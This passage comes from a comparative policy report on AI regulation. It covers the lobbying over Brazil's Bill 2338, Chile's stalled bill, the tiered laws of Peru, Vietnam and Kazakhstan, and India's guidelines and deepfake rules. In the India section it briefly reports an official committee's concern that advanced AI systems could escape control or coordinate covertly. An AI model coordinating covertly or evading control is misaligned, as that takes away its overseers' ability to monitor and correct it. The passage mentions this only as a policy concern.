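Claimants and judges apply these rules, so enforcement does not depend on a regulator having enough staff. A frontier developer could face Brazilian lawsuits under the new law before the ANPD had opened an investigation. However, reversing the burden of proof helps only those who have suffered identifiable harm, so it does little about risks that have not yet caused harm.

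By July 2024 Gomes had also dropped the single AI authority from the Senate's version of the bill, in favour of a network called the National System for AI Regulation and Governance (SIA, from its Portuguese initials). Existing regulators would apply the law in their own sectors: Anatel in telecommunications, Anvisa in health, Anac in aviation and the Central Bank in finance. The ANPD would coordinate them. Zanatta and Rielli report that businesses in many industries had asked for this because they did not want a new state agency with so much power.

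A general-purpose chatbot belongs to no particular sector, so under a purely sectoral system its developer might have no regulator. The bill fills this gap by giving the ANPD full regulatory powers over any economic activity without its own regulator. Marcos Rogério, Mecias de Jesus and Carlos Portinho, another Liberal Party senator, proposed deleting the article that does this. Mecias de Jesus and Portinho argued that it duplicated another provision and concentrated too much power in one body. Gomes kept the power and clarified the wording. Regulation of frontier developers may depend on this provision more than on any other that survived the amendments.

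### The lobbying over the Senate text

By late 2024, few of the main groups were asking for no law at all. Companies had their own reason to want one, since the lack of a specific framework left them legally uncertain, according to a later study by the industry federation of the state of Minas Gerais (FIEMG, 2025). Companies and rights groups disagreed mainly about how heavy the duties should be, and most of the late changes to the bill favoured business.

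Labour was the clearest case. Gomes published a new version on 28 November, after the bill had been stuck for months. At the request of the National Confederation of Industry (CNI), he had removed protections for workers, including provisions on mass layoffs and on workers' participation in impact assessments. He kept guidelines for public policy, such as support for training. Marcos Rogério wanted to delete these too, arguing that they were excessive bureaucracy and could discourage the use of AI. Humberto Costa and Rogério Carvalho of the governing Workers' Party wanted to add a guarantee that a human would review any automated decision to discipline or dismiss an employee. Gomes rejected both proposals, saying that the guidelines were a minimum and that the executive should develop the policy.

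The Senate text also reduces companies' paperwork by making the preliminary assessment, in which a company works out which tier its system belongs to, good practice rather than compulsory. A company that does one can use it to show compliance. Gomes wrote that he had loosened the rules on assessments out of respect for economic freedom. He had also accepted parts of amendments from six senators, among them Marcos Pontes and Laércio Oliveira, who thought the impact assessment too demanding. When Mecias de Jesus, Izalci Lucas and Efraim Filho asked for further cuts, he replied that he had already cut enough.

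The change to the preliminary assessment may weaken the whole tier system. The heavy duties apply only to high-risk systems, and a company that never checks whether its system is high-risk is unlikely to carry them out. A regulator might not learn of the system until somebody complains. The EU AI Act also relies on developers to classify their own systems, but a developer that claims an exemption for a listed use must keep a written record that the authorities can inspect.

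The fight over internet platforms involved frontier developers directly. Earlier versions of the bill treated AI systems in internet applications, such as those that choose which posts users see, as high-risk. An article in Brasil de Fato, a left-wing news site, named Google and Meta, along with the CNI, among the bill's opponents. Marcos Rogério, Mecias de Jesus and Izalci Lucas proposed taking these systems off the high-risk list. Gomes agreed on 3 December, saying that the category was too vague and that the law must never become a means of restricting free expression. A later Brasil de Fato article (2024) describes the risk levels in the text that passed.

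Rogério Carvalho had proposed a narrower rule to cover large-scale distribution of content on services that children use. Gomes rejected it because the bill already banned systems for producing child sexual abuse material. That is a weak reason, since the ban doesn't restrict what recommendation systems show children.

On 3 December Gomes rejected Marcos Rogério's Amendment 157, under which only a specific law could regulate online content where freedom of expression is at stake, including the use of AI to moderate or recommend posts. By 5 December, according to the Senate's record, the committee had accepted it, which further improved the platforms' position. Because the high-risk list is open, regulators could have put recommendation systems back on it by themselves, but under the amendment they would probably need a new act of Congress. The same negotiations reportedly removed an article,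 numbered 31 in Gomes's report, on identifying foreseeable risks to rights, the environment and information.

These concessions protected Google's and Meta's feeds but not their AI models. Several senators tried to limit the duties on general-purpose and generative AI to high-risk systems, but Gomes refused.

Rights groups had wanted a law for a different reason from business. The Coalizão Direitos na Rede, an alliance of digital rights organisations, argued in its *Nota Técnica • Projeto de Lei N° 2338/2023* (2023) that without regulation AI would reproduce the racism and other discrimination already present in Brazilian society. Data Privacy Brasil publicly protested against the bill's dilution in November 2024 but supported the December text because the fundamental rights and the basic tier structure had survived. Its staff worried about a further attempt to weaken the bill by limiting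 regulators' power to add high-risk uses, but that attempt failed.

Artists and the music industry focused on copyright. In April 2024 Pro-Música Brasil (2024), the record companies' association, and other bodies asked senators to protect creators' work from being used in AI without the creators' consent, citing the newly approved European Act. In December the singers Caetano Veloso, Chico Buarque and Milton Nascimento and the actress Fernanda Torres signed a letter to the senators. Marcos Rogério argued that copyright was too complicated for a general AI law and should be removed from the bill. Gomes kept the copyright provisions, with changes meant to balance the interests of the industries involved.

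When Gomes presented the final version, he could cite support from the banking federation Febraban, the private health sector, São Paulo's industrialists and the Coalizão Direitos na Rede. This broad support explains the easy vote, and may also explain why the text leaves the details of so many duties to be settled later.

The federal government's position was less clear. An article in Brasil de Fato accused it of helping to dismantle the proposal in November 2024, after earlier pressing for more protection. President Luiz Inácio Lula da Silva had just called for global AI governance at the G20 summit. Zanatta and Rielli thought the government was possibly behind the attempt to limit the regulators' power. Its later conduct suggests that it wants both regulation and investment. It proposed data-centre tax breaks that it expected to cost 7.2 billion reais between 2026 and 2028, and sent Congress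 a bill to give the AI regulators a firmer legal basis.

### The companion bill

The executive presented that second bill in December 2025 to address a constitutional problem with Bill 2338. In Brazil, only the president may propose laws that create federal executive bodies or reorganise their functions. Bill 2338 came from a senator, but it would create the SIA and give the ANPD new tasks. The Supreme Federal Court has struck down laws with this kind of defect and has held that the president's signature does not fix it. The companion bill therefore proposes the regulatory system in the president's name.

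Without it, a frontier developer that received an order from the ANPD under the new law could challenge the ANPD's authority to issue the order instead of defending its own conduct, and the case might take years in court. If Bill 2338 passed alone, its duties would apply, but the regulators' powers would be in doubt.

### Two years in the Chamber

The Chamber gave the bill to a special committee, with Aguinaldo Ribeiro of the centre-right Progressistas party as rapporteur. Data Privacy Brasil (2025) counted twelve public hearings between 20 May and 30 September 2025, and the committee held a seminar in Fortaleza in November. The committee's leaders then planned a vote for May 2026 but missed that date.

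In early June, Hugo Motta, the Chamber's president, set a new timetable, aiming for a committee vote by 9 June and a full Chamber vote by the end of the month (PB Agora, *Hugo prevê votar regulamentação da IA até o final de junho*, 2026). On 9 June he ruled out a vote that week because Ribeiro had not finished his report, other bills were blocking the agenda, and Motta wanted an agreement with the Senate first (Lins, *Motta adia votação da regulamentação da IA e aguarda acordo com Senado*, 2026). The agreement matters because any bill the Chamber amends must return to the Senate, which decides whether to accept the changes.

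By mid-July Congress had postponed the vote until after the October general election. Startupi's *Congresso adia fechamento do Marco Legal e IA habitará no limbo legal* (2026) pointed out that companies meanwhile had to adapt to strict and immediate demands from the Superior Electoral Court, which runs Brazil's elections and makes rules for campaigns. So Brazil had some binding AI rules in 2026, but they came from a court and concerned the election.

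The election did not break the deadlock over Bill 2338, and the Chamber had still not voted on it by early December. On 1 October, three days before the first round, Senado Notícias' *Descartada em encontro de EUA e China, regulação da IA é analisada* (2026) still described the bill as under discussion in the Chamber, with 37 other proposals attached to it. In November the deputies were focused on a different technology bill, which would give the competition authority more power over digital platforms, but Altoé (2026) reported in *Câmara adia novamente votação do projeto de lei de mercados digitais* that they postponed that vote too.

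Ribeiro's views suggest that his version will be lighter than the Senate's. In June he called for a "living law" on AI, presumably one that is easy to update. *Deputado que relatou incentivos bilionários atua para enfraquecer PL das Big Techs* (Prado, 2026) reports that he favours more flexible obligations for the sector. He was also the rapporteur for the data centre tax breaks, and visited Google, Meta and Microsoft on a publicly funded trip. Humberto Ribeiro, a director of the campaign group Sleeping Giants Brasil, accuses the deputy of stripping the AI rules of substance while helping to block the bill on digital markets. These charges come from opponents, and visiting companies is a normal part of a rapporteur's work. But the Senate's rapporteur made concessions while also trying to keep the support of rights groups and artists, and there is less sign of that in the Chamber.

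Bill 2338 and its companion will remain pending when the new Congress takes office on 1 February 2027. The Chamber archives many unfinished proposals when a legislature ends, but its standing rules exempt bills that came from the Senate or the president. The special committee is temporary and will expire with the legislature, so the new Chamber will have to send Bill 2338 to another committee or straight to a floor vote, possibly under a different rapporteur. Both houses also elect their presidents in February, so work on the agreement that Motta was seeking with the Senate may have to start again.

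An AI law of some kind still looks more likely than not. Business, rights groups and artists have all supported one, and the government has backed it with a bill of its own. The law's contents are much less certain, because the Chamber can rewrite any provision that survived the Senate.

The bill would also take effect slowly. Under the Senate text, the rules on prohibited uses, general-purpose models and copyright would apply after about six months, and most of the rest after two years. If the president signed a law on those terms in mid-2027, frontier developers would have their first duties in Brazil around the start of 2028, but the high-risk tier would not apply until mid-2029. Europe's postponed high-risk duties should already apply by then, so Brazil would have given up the chance to impose such duties first.

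## Chile's bill and the tiered laws of Peru, Vietnam and Kazakhstan

Chile's AI bill, like Brazil's, has passed one house of Congress and is pending in the other. Brazil's government has supported its bill with a second one, but the Chilean government that took office in March 2026 wants to replace the bill it inherited, including the EU-style risk tiers. Peru, Vietnam and Kazakhstan already have tiered rules in force, so they are the better test of how much of a copied law remains once it takes effect.

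### The four tiers of the Chilean bill

President Gabriel Boric's government introduced Bill 16821-19 on 7 May 2024, and Congress merged it with a motion legislators had filed the year before. The bill's explanatory statement, *Mensaje de S.E. el Presidente de la República* (Ministerio Secretaría General de la Presidencia, 2024), describes its risk-based approach as similar to the European Act's.

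*Ley de inteligencia artificial*, by Amunátegui, Aránguiz and Jara (2025) of the Universidad Católica de Chile, quotes the tiers in the version of Chile's bill that reached the Senate. The top tier covers uses incompatible with fundamental rights, and the bill bans selling or operating systems intended for them. High-risk uses pose a significant risk to fundamental rights, especially if the system fails or someone misuses it. Limited-risk uses carry a minor risk of manipulating, deceiving or misleading the people who interact with the system, a description that would fit most chatbots. All other uses have "no evident risk".

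The bill's prohibited uses are close to the EU's. Boric's statement listed subliminal manipulation, the exploitation of vulnerable groups, social scoring, the mass scraping of facial images, and emotion recognition at work, in schools, in policing and at borders. According to CNN Chile's *Avanza en el Senado proyecto de ley que regula los sistemas* (2026), the text now before the Senate also bans live biometric recognition in public places, with narrow exceptions, and reserves its strictest duties for AI in education, employment, health and public order. In the government's original version, these duties, including those on risk management and human oversight, closely followed the EU's.

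Under Chile's bill, companies would decide which tier their systems belong to. The science ministry says the bill requires no prior authorisation and that regulators would check high-risk systems only afterwards. This spares Chile the cost of building a certification system, but it depends on companies being honest. Experts consulted on the bill in 2024 doubted that they would be, because a company that lacks the means to meet the high-risk duties has good reason not to declare that it uses AI at all. Brazil's bill has the same weakness, since it makes the preliminary assessment optional.

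Chile's bill defines an incident more broadly than the EU does. Both definitions include deaths, serious harm to health, serious disruption of essential services, violations of fundamental rights, and harm to property or the environment. But the Chilean bill does not require property damage to be serious, and it adds copyright infringement. It also defines the "use" of an AI system to include its development and testing. Under these two definitions, training a model on pirated books could be a reportable incident if a company covered by the law did it. The drafters probably did not intend this, and the frontier developers train their models outside Chile anyway. The experts consulted in 2024 also found the procedure for handling serious incidents inadequate and asked for explicit criteria.

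The Personal Data Protection Agency, created under a 2024 law, would enforce the bill. Fines could reach roughly US$1.5 million (20,000 UTM, an inflation-linked Chilean unit). For a prohibited practice, the EU can fine a company up to €35 million or 7% of its worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. The Chilean bill's duties would apply only to Chilean companies and foreign ones domiciled in Chile, so they would not cover a California developer with no domicile there.

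### What the critics wanted, and what the Chamber cut

The Chamber of Deputies' committee on science and the future heard more than 35 witnesses in 2023 and 2024. Amunátegui and colleagues summarise the objections, but they are not neutral observers because Amunátegui was one of the critics. Amazon argued that the definitions of unacceptable and high risk were too broad and that the bill might contradict existing law. ALAI, a Latin American association of internet companies, expected heavy paperwork and legal uncertainty, particularly over the risk categories and civil liability. Chile's transparency council, a public body, worried about needless restrictions on systems already in use. Another witness pointed out that a model with many purposes is hard to assign to one tier.

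Some critics thought the bill too weak in important areas. It would give the data protection agency broad new powers with no clear increase in its budget. It also had no rule against tampering with the data used to build AI systems, a danger that Amunátegui and colleagues consider particularly serious.

The science ministry also discussed the bill in three working groups, one of them with industry, according to *Proyecto Ley IA* (2025), a slide presentation. The government amended its own bill five times. By the time the Chamber passed the bill in October 2025, the text had shrunk from 32 permanent articles to 18. The Chamber had also removed the technical council on AI, whose composition one witness had criticised. The council was supposed to define the tiers, as Radio Nuevo Mundo's *Con enfoque basado en riesgos, gobierno presenta proyecto de ley* (2024) reported when the bill was introduced.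 Without the council, the tiers depend more on general definitions that critics already found too broad.

The shortened bill keeps the four tiers, the prohibitions and the fines. Having fewer articles doesn't necessarily make it weaker, since critics had called several of its definitions redundant. Industry got less bureaucracy, but not the change of approach that many of the critics wanted.

Amunátegui and colleagues propose such a change. They would drop the tiers and leave AI to each sector's regulator, since a chatbot raises different legal problems in customer service than in surgery. They would also set minimum technical standards for building any AI system, whatever its use, and base liability for harm mainly on how the developer trained the system. The law would presume that a company had taken due care if it was certified under a recognised standard, such as ISO/IEC 42001 on the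 management of AI systems.

The proposal is meant to be lighter than the bill, but it is aimed more directly at frontier developers because it includes standards for how they train models, whereas the tiers cover how a hospital or employer uses one. The presumption of due care would remove much of this pressure on developers, because ISO/IEC 42001 certifies a company's management procedures rather than the safety of a particular model. Anthropic, for example, has held the certificate since early 2025.

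### The Kast government's change of course

José Antonio Kast, a conservative, succeeded Boric on 11 March 2026. His science minister, Ximena Lincolao, called the inherited bill "incongruente" (incoherent), according to T13's *El radical cambio que prepara Kast al proyecto de ley* (2026). The government preferred to follow the United States and Singapore, which it associated with investment and innovation, and at the end of August it promised to replace the whole text within days. Corvalán (2026), in *Las advertencias que asoman con el giro del gobierno en la ley*, says the government wants a more flexible model than Europe's preventive one, and reports experts' warnings that cutting bureaucracy must not leave rights unprotected. In September Lincolao took the debate to Washington, where her delegation's programme included the White House (Corvalán (2026), in *Con visitas a la NASA y a la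 Casa Blanca*).

By early November the government still had not filed its replacement. The Senate's committee on science and the future went ahead without it and unanimously approved the "idea of legislating", which endorses having a law on the subject but leaves its content open. The bill can now go to the full Senate. The committee provisionally set 4 December as the deadline for amendments and expected the ministry's proposal by then.

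The unanimous vote is weaker evidence of support than it looks. Danielle Zaror, a law professor at the Universidad de Chile, said in July that enthusiasm for the bill was low across the parties, including among the senators who took their seats this year. Gutiérrez and Hurtado (2026), in *Regulación sobre inteligencia artificial en América Latina y el Caribe*, report her remarks and conclude that the bill has little political viability. A senator who disliked the tiers could still have voted for the idea of legislating, knowing the government intended to rewrite them. In 2023 the same committee held that Chile was not ready for a framework law and should first find out where AI had left gaps in existing laws.

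La Tribuna's *Chile avanza hacia una ley que podría prohibir usos de la inteligencia* (2026) contrasts the bill, which ties duties to a system's risk tier, with the government's preference for looser requirements that vary with the setting and the likely consequences. Chile may well pass an AI law of the kind the government wants. A law with the bill's present four tiers looks unlikely before Kast's term ends in March 2030, because he can veto it and Congress would need two-thirds majorities to override him.

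Narrower bills have done better. In July 2026 the Chamber gave general approval to a bill against deepfakes, with 128 votes in favour. Cooperativa's *Diputados aprobaron en general proyecto que regula la IA* (2026) describes the bill's new "right to digital integrity" and its requirements for platforms and content creators. Zaror praised a separate reform that would extend the crime of identity theft to AI imitations of a person's voice or image, because it closes a specific gap in the law. She criticised the general AI bill for importing foreign rules without considering how they fit. For example, it applies the Civil Code's ordinary liability rules to AI, which conflicts with Chile's existing special rules for road accidents and for harm caused by the state.

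### Peru: a short law and a long regulation

Peru enacted Law 31814 in July 2023, a year before the EU finished its Act. It was the first law in Latin America devoted to promoting AI, a brief text that set out principles but no concrete duties. The executive added the risk tiers in an implementing regulation, issued by decree on 9 September 2025.

That regulation went through three versions, which Gianfranco Mejía of the Universidad Peruana de Ciencias Aplicadas described at the event where Zaror spoke. The May 2024 draft applied only to the public sector. The November 2024 draft extended the rules to everyone and, in Mejía's view, demanded more of private companies than a law meant to promote AI could support. The final version still applies to everyone but sets stricter rules for the state.

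It has three tiers. "Undue" risk is prohibited, high risk is allowed with restrictions, and acceptable risk is subject only to general principles. Public bodies must assess the impact of their high-risk systems, but private companies can choose whether to. Gutiérrez and Hurtado write that, for companies, complying with technical standards is closer to an encouragement than a requirement. Many of the prohibitions also have conditions, so their scope will depend on how officials apply them in each case.

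Peru's lead authority, the Secretariat of Government and Digital Transformation, can monitor public bodies and report them to the comptroller, but it cannot inspect or punish private companies. That work falls to sector regulators, the consumer and competition agency Indecopi, the data protection authority and the cybercrime police, each under its own powers. A frontier developer that broke the regulation could therefore come under any of several agencies, none of which is responsible for AI as such.

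The regulation took effect on 22 January 2026, but its duties fall due in stages, the first in September 2026 and the last in September 2030, more than seven years after Congress passed the law. The government approved a national AI strategy in April 2026 and has adopted ISO/IEC 42001 as a Peruvian technical standard, but as of August it had not set up the promised sandbox or issued ethical guidelines.

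Companies also have a good legal argument against the regulation. A decree is supposed to fill in the details of a law, but this one creates prohibitions and duties that are not in the law. Mejía expects private companies to raise this defence as soon as an authority tries to enforce the duties against them. Brazil's government wrote its companion bill to prevent a similar challenge to regulators' powers. Peru could do the same by putting the duties into a statute, but its Congress has concentrated on other things. About fifty AI bills were pending by mid-2026, and the best known of the AI laws already passed increases the penalties for crimes committed with AI.

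### Vietnam and Kazakhstan

Vietnam's National Assembly passed its Law on Artificial Intelligence on 10 December 2025, and it took effect on 1 March 2026. Drafts had four risk tiers, with unacceptable risk at the top. The final law has three (high, medium and low) and puts its prohibitions in a separate article, which changes the law's layout more than its substance. The prohibitions include using AI to deceive people with simulations of real persons or events, exploiting vulnerable groups, and spreading fabricated content that seriously endangers national security or public order.

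The duties fall on developers, suppliers and deployers of AI systems. The supplier classifies its own system and, if the result is medium or high risk, must notify the Ministry of Science and Technology before putting the system into use, which Brazil's Senate text does not require. The medium tier covers systems that could mislead users who do not realise they are dealing with AI or looking at AI-generated content. ChatGPT would probably belong there, which would constrain OpenAI slightly by requiring it to file a classification that the government might otherwise never have received.

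High-risk systems must also pass a conformity assessment. The prime minister decides which systems count as high-risk and which of them need outside certification. The government sets the details by decree, so how strict the law is depends heavily on these later rules. Drafts had linked fines to a company's turnover, but the enacted text leaves the amounts to the government. Systems already in operation when the law took effect have until March 2027 to comply, or until September 2027 in health, education and finance.

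President Kassym-Jomart Tokayev signed Kazakhstan's AI law on 17 November 2025, and it took effect two months later. It sorts systems into minimal, medium and high risk, and applies to those who own, operate or use them. Its prohibitions resemble those in the EU Act and cover manipulation, exploitation of vulnerability, social scoring, emotion recognition without consent, and live biometric identification in public places, with exceptions. Companies must tell people when they are using AI and must label synthetic content. A ministry for AI and digital development, which Tokayev set up weeks before signing the law, is in charge.

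Kazakhstan set its penalties immediately, in amendments to its code of administrative offences. A large company that fails to label AI content or to manage the risks of a high-risk system faces a fine of roughly 1,000 US dollars for a first offence. That is less than a frontier developer would pay for a legal opinion on whether the law applied. The government can exert more pressure in other ways, such as blocking a service or refusing to buy it, but it could already do so before it passed an AI law.

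Both laws also restrict political content, directly or by reference to other legislation. If they lead a developer to change its product, the developer might filter what its chatbot tells Kazakh or Vietnamese users about their governments. That would be a constraint, but not the kind most supporters of AI regulation want.

### The four texts compared

| | Chile (bill) | Peru | Vietnam | Kazakhstan |
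|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tiers | Unacceptable, high, limited, no evident risk | Undue, high, acceptable | High, medium, low, with separate prohibitions | High, medium, minimal, with separate prohibitions |
| Prohibited uses | Social scoring, harmful manipulation, live biometric recognition in public (with exceptions), among others | "Undue" uses, many of them subject to conditions | Harmful deception with simulated people or events, exploitation of vulnerable groups, dangerous fabricated content | Manipulation, social scoring, emotion recognition without consent, among others |
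| Authority | Personal Data Protection Agency | Secretariat of Government and Digital Transformation, which cannot punish companies; sector regulators | Ministry of Science and Technology | Ministry of Artificial Intelligence and Digital Development |
| Date of effect | None; the bill is in the Senate | 22 January 2026, with duties phased in until September 2030 | 1 March 2026; existing systems have until March or September 2027 | January 2026 |
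| First enforcement | None | No known case against a frontier developer | No known case against a frontier developer | No known case against a frontier developer |

We can't yet infer much about the regulators' intentions from the empty last row. Peru's first deadline passed only three months ago, and most of the systems that Vietnam's law covers are still in their grace period. The gap is harder to explain for Kazakhstan, whose rules have applied for almost a year, but foreign media would be unlikely to report a fine of a thousand dollars.

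### Which countries pass tiered laws

Brazil's tiered bill has been pending for three and a half years and Chile's for two and a half. In both countries the government must bargain with an independent legislature. The three sets of rules in force came from governments that did not have to bargain much. Peru's executive wrote the tiers into a decree. Vietnam is a one-party state, and its assembly passed the law within months of the first public draft. In Kazakhstan the president's party controlled the lower house. Five countries are too few to establish a pattern, and South Korea's elected parliament did pass an AI law. Still, the three successes are not evidence that Brazil's or Chile's bill will pass soon.

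Gutiérrez and Hurtado find that in Latin America and the Caribbean, narrow AI reforms pass and take effect more easily, while most comprehensive bills remain pending. They counted 716 AI rules and proposed rules in the region up to 3 July 2026. Of these, 113 had been approved, 165 had been shelved and 423 were still under discussion. About two in five of the 278 approved or shelved had therefore succeeded, but the count includes decrees, court resolutions and amendments to criminal codes. Only 109 of the 716 are general laws or bills on AI.

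Tiered AI laws are therefore hard to enact, though AI regulation in general is not. A country can respond to public alarm about deepfakes with a criminal law of a few articles, and it then has less reason to spend years on a tiered framework. The narrower law does not require frontier developers to document or test anything.

The texts also tend to become weaker as they move toward adoption, usually in the parts that apply to private companies. Peru made impact assessments voluntary for these companies, Vietnam dropped turnover-based fines from its law, and Chile's Chamber removed the council that was to define the tiers. Prohibitions are more likely to survive, perhaps because few companies want to defend social scoring and most frontier developers do not sell it. Brazil is a partial exception, since its Senate kept the duties on general-purpose models.

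## India and the African Union's members: guidelines, strategies and draft laws

India has no AI act, no statutory risk tiers and, as of early December 2026, no government AI bill before Parliament, although it often appears on lists of countries that follow the EU's model. It relies on voluntary guidelines, older laws and a few binding rules on deepfakes and other synthetic content. Most African governments are at an earlier stage. The African Union (AU) has a non-binding continental strategy, and the national texts are mostly drafts, some of which borrow the EU's tiers.

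### Why India chose guidelines

In July 2025 India's Ministry of Electronics and Information Technology (MeitY) appointed a committee to write a framework for AI. MeitY published the resulting *India AI Governance Guidelines* (2025) in November. The committee wanted existing regulators to govern the uses of AI in their own sectors, not the underlying technology. It concluded that India did not need a separate AI law "at this stage", given its current assessment of the risks.

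The committee's main reason was that existing law covers many of the harms. The Information Technology Act of 2000 and the criminal code apply to a deepfake that impersonates someone, and the data protection act of 2023 applies to a company that trains a model on personal data without consent. Where the committee found gaps, it preferred to amend the relevant law. One of its examples was a gap that a legislature copying the EU's list of high-risk uses might have missed. AI models that analyse radiology images could reveal the sex of a foetus, so the law against sex-selective abortion may need changes.

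The committee also had economic reasons. It wanted AI to raise productivity and create jobs, and one of its seven principles, or sutras, was "Innovation over Restraint". S. Krishnan, the ministry's most senior official, told reporters that the government had deliberately avoided prescriptive regulation for the time being, according to Mondaq's *MeitY releases India AI Governance Guidelines with deliberate focus on enabling innovation*. The committee also noted that India had limited regulatory resources and no lead regulator for emerging technologies, which is a good reason not to copy a law that needs a lead regulator and the resources to enforce it.

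Under the guidelines, an AI Governance Group would coordinate policy across ministries, with advice from a Technology and Policy Expert Committee. The AI Safety Institute would do research, draft standards and test systems. Sector regulators, such as the Reserve Bank in finance, would remain responsible for enforcement. The government's summary, PIB's *India AI Governance Guidelines* (2026), still listed the group and the committee as recommendations in February 2026. The telecoms regulator has since shown how the sectoral approach might work, publishing draft guidelines on the responsible use of AI in telecoms on 30 October 2026, based on the seven sutras. Rai's *TRAI & AI* (2026) discusses them as a roadmap for the whole country.

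The guidelines take a light-touch approach but still address frontier AI. The committee listed loss of control over AI systems among six kinds of risk, and it worried that advanced systems might coordinate covertly. It proposed human oversight at critical decision points, audit trails and regular testing, especially in critical sectors such as energy and telecoms. It also proposed a national database of AI incidents, to which companies could report without fear of penalties.

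These proposals impose no obligations on developers. The committee expected to encourage voluntary measures with incentives such as certification and access to sandboxes, and to make some of those measures mandatory as the industry matured. It also called for a risk classification suited to India, so India could still adopt risk tiers, though they might not match Europe's. The committee's examples of "systemic risk" were market concentration, geopolitical instability and changes in regulation, whereas the EU uses the term for the dangers of the most capable models.

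### The advisory that lasted two weeks

India had tried something much stricter twenty months earlier. On 1 March 2024, an advisory from MeitY told online platforms to get the government's explicit permission before offering "under-tested" or "unreliable" AI models to Indian users. Platforms also had to label such models as fallible, make users consent to a warning about errors, prevent bias and threats to election integrity, and report to the ministry within fifteen days.

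An answer from Google's Gemini triggered the advisory. A journalist had asked whether Prime Minister Narendra Modi's policies were fascist, and the reply outraged the government a few weeks before a general election. Rajeev Chandrasekhar, the junior IT minister, called Gemini's handling of the question malicious and unlawful. The Internet Governance Project's *Unpacking India's new AI advisory* (2024) pointed out that Krutrim, an Indian chatbot launched shortly before, had given many inaccurate and invented answers but attracted far less attention. This suggests that the government cared more about what a foreign model had written than about testing.

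The technology industry reacted angrily. Critics compared the permission requirement to the "licence raj", the system of permits that used to govern Indian business. Aravind Srinivas, the chief executive of the AI search company Perplexity, called it a "bad move by India" in a post quoted by IPRMENTLAW (2024). Start-ups feared that only large companies could afford to comply. Chandrasekhar replied on social media that the advisory did not apply to start-ups, though its text did not exempt them. The advisory also did not define "under-tested" or "unreliable".

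MeitY replaced the advisory on 15 March, just before the first reports would have been due. The new version dropped the permission and reporting requirements but kept the labelling requirement. The Indian law firm AZB & Partners, in *MeitY Revises AI Advisory, Does Away with Government Permission Requirement* (2024), concluded that this version was not binding either, because the ministry had not issued it under any applicable provision of the IT Act. The senior IT minister, Ashwini Vaishnaw, had said the first version was not binding within days of its release.

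The permission requirement could have strongly constrained frontier developers by delaying or preventing the release of models in India. But it had no clear legal basis or penalty, and the government did not defend it. Google did limit Gemini's answers about Indian elections that month, but the advisory was probably not the main cause, because Google had already announced limits on election questions in December 2023.

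Karthik Nachiappan of the National University of Singapore views the reversal more favourably. His *India's Nimble AI Approach* (2024) presents it as evidence of agility, because the government found that its rule would harm start-ups and quickly changed course, while keeping a "hammer" ready in case AI spread misinformation. He also thinks India's approach grew out of its own market and companies rather than a model from the Global North. Later events support him on both points, as the government used the "hammer" again in 2026, against deepfakes.

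### Binding rules on synthetic content

MeitY published draft rules on AI-generated content in October 2025 and final rules on 10 February 2026, which took effect ten days later. The final rules amend existing rules under the IT Act for "intermediaries", meaning companies that store or transmit content for others. Pattanaik (2026), in *From Guidelines to Law*, calls the amendments India's first binding rules specific to AI.

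The rules apply to audio, images and video that a computer has created or altered so that they seem real. They exclude routine editing, such as adjusting colours, and most documents and teaching materials. They also exclude ordinary chatbot text, so they matter to a frontier developer mainly if it offers image, video or voice generation.

The duties are fairly heavy, according to Hogan Lovells' *India introduces mandatory labelling for AI and 3-hour takedown for illegal content* (2026). A company that offers a generation tool must:

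- label the output prominently and embed permanent metadata that identifies the tool's provider
- prevent anyone from removing these markers through its service
- use technical measures to stop users from making unlawful content, including child sexual abuse material, intimate images without consent, false documents and deceptive portrayals of people or events
- warn users about the legal consequences of misuse

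Social media platforms with more than five million registered users in India must also ask people whether their uploads are synthetic and check the answers. All intermediaries must remove content within three hours of an official or court order, down from thirty-six.

These rules came before the EU's equivalents, a marking duty and a ban on systems that readily produce sexual images without consent, which took effect between August and December 2026. For several months, India required frontier developers to do things that the EU did not. Google and OpenAI were already embedding hidden markers in generated images, so the visible label was probably the main change for them. The duty to block unlawful output could have had more effect, but a developer can often meet it with a filter for Indian users, without changing the model.

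The ministry has since suggested that a label should stay visible for the whole length of a video, and on 30 March 2026 it published a draft that would make its own advisories binding. Intermediaries in India have a "safe harbour" from liability for what their users post, as long as they exercise due diligence. ThePrint's *Comply or lose safe harbour* explains that platforms could previously contest or ignore an advisory without losing this immunity. Under the draft, due diligence would include obeying any "clarification, advisory, order, direction" or guideline that the ministry issues under the new rule, as quoted in Chambers' *India tightens oversight on AI generated content under IT rules*. A law firm writing on Mondaq expects the wider rules to cover AI-driven services as well. If such a rule had been in force in March 2024, a platform that released a model without permission might have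 risked its immunity.

In *India proposed rules to expand online censorship* (2026), Human Rights Watch objects that ministry guidance would replace court orders and formal government notifications, and that the rules would hold ordinary users who comment on current affairs to the same code of ethics as news publishers. A government could use this kind of power to make a frontier developer remove a dangerous feature or to make it remove criticism of the government, and the Gemini episode suggests the second use is at least as likely.

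### India's change of mind about a law

The government's position began to shift a few months after the guidelines came out. On 19 December 2025 it was still telling the upper house of Parliament that India did not need a single AI law. By April 2026 it had formed an AI Governance and Economic Group, which officials expected to push for a common legal framework. Aryan (2026) reported in *Govt body plans legal framework for AI companies* that the framework would apply to every company offering AI tools in India, including developers of large language models. On 3 July Krishnan said that "probably the time has come to look at a separate legislation" (The Pioneer, *Time has come for separate AI law, says IT Secretary*, 2026).

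Later that month Krishnan said that India was studying both the American and the European approaches. He noted that the United States, once the loudest opponent of AI regulation, was now controlling access to certain frontier models (IANS's *India working on balanced AI regulatory framework with safeguards, innovation in focus* (2026)). On 8 October Vaishnaw promised a consultation paper within a month, with safety as its most important subject and deepfakes as a particular concern (IANS's *Govt coming out with paper on AI regulations next month* (2026)). Two weeks later he said that the risks of AI now warranted a law, but he gave no reason for the change and described no specific duties (EconoTimes' *India Plans Public Consultation on AI Law in Coming Weeks* (2026)).

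The consultation paper had not appeared by 6 December. Hindustan Times' *MeitY cites developments in advanced AI models as consultation paper delayed* (2026) reports that the ministry attributed the delay to developments in advanced AI models, and mentions global concern over AI and encryption. If frontier models are the reason for the delay, the eventual law may regulate them more directly than the guidelines do. Individual members of Parliament have introduced AI bills, but no private member's bill has become law in India since 1970.

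India could therefore regulate frontier developers without adopting the European tiers. Some Indian commentators do want the tiers, but mainly for other reasons. Pattanaik argues for an AI act that borrows the EU's risk-based design and holds the state to the same standard as business. Pattanaik's central example is a widow in Hyderabad who lost her subsidised rice because a state government's computer system confused her late husband with a car owner of a similar name. No law required an official to check the decision or explain it. The proposed act might well have helped her, but its duties would have fallen on the government of Telangana and its suppliers, not on a company that trains frontier models.

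### Does the lighter approach constrain developers more?

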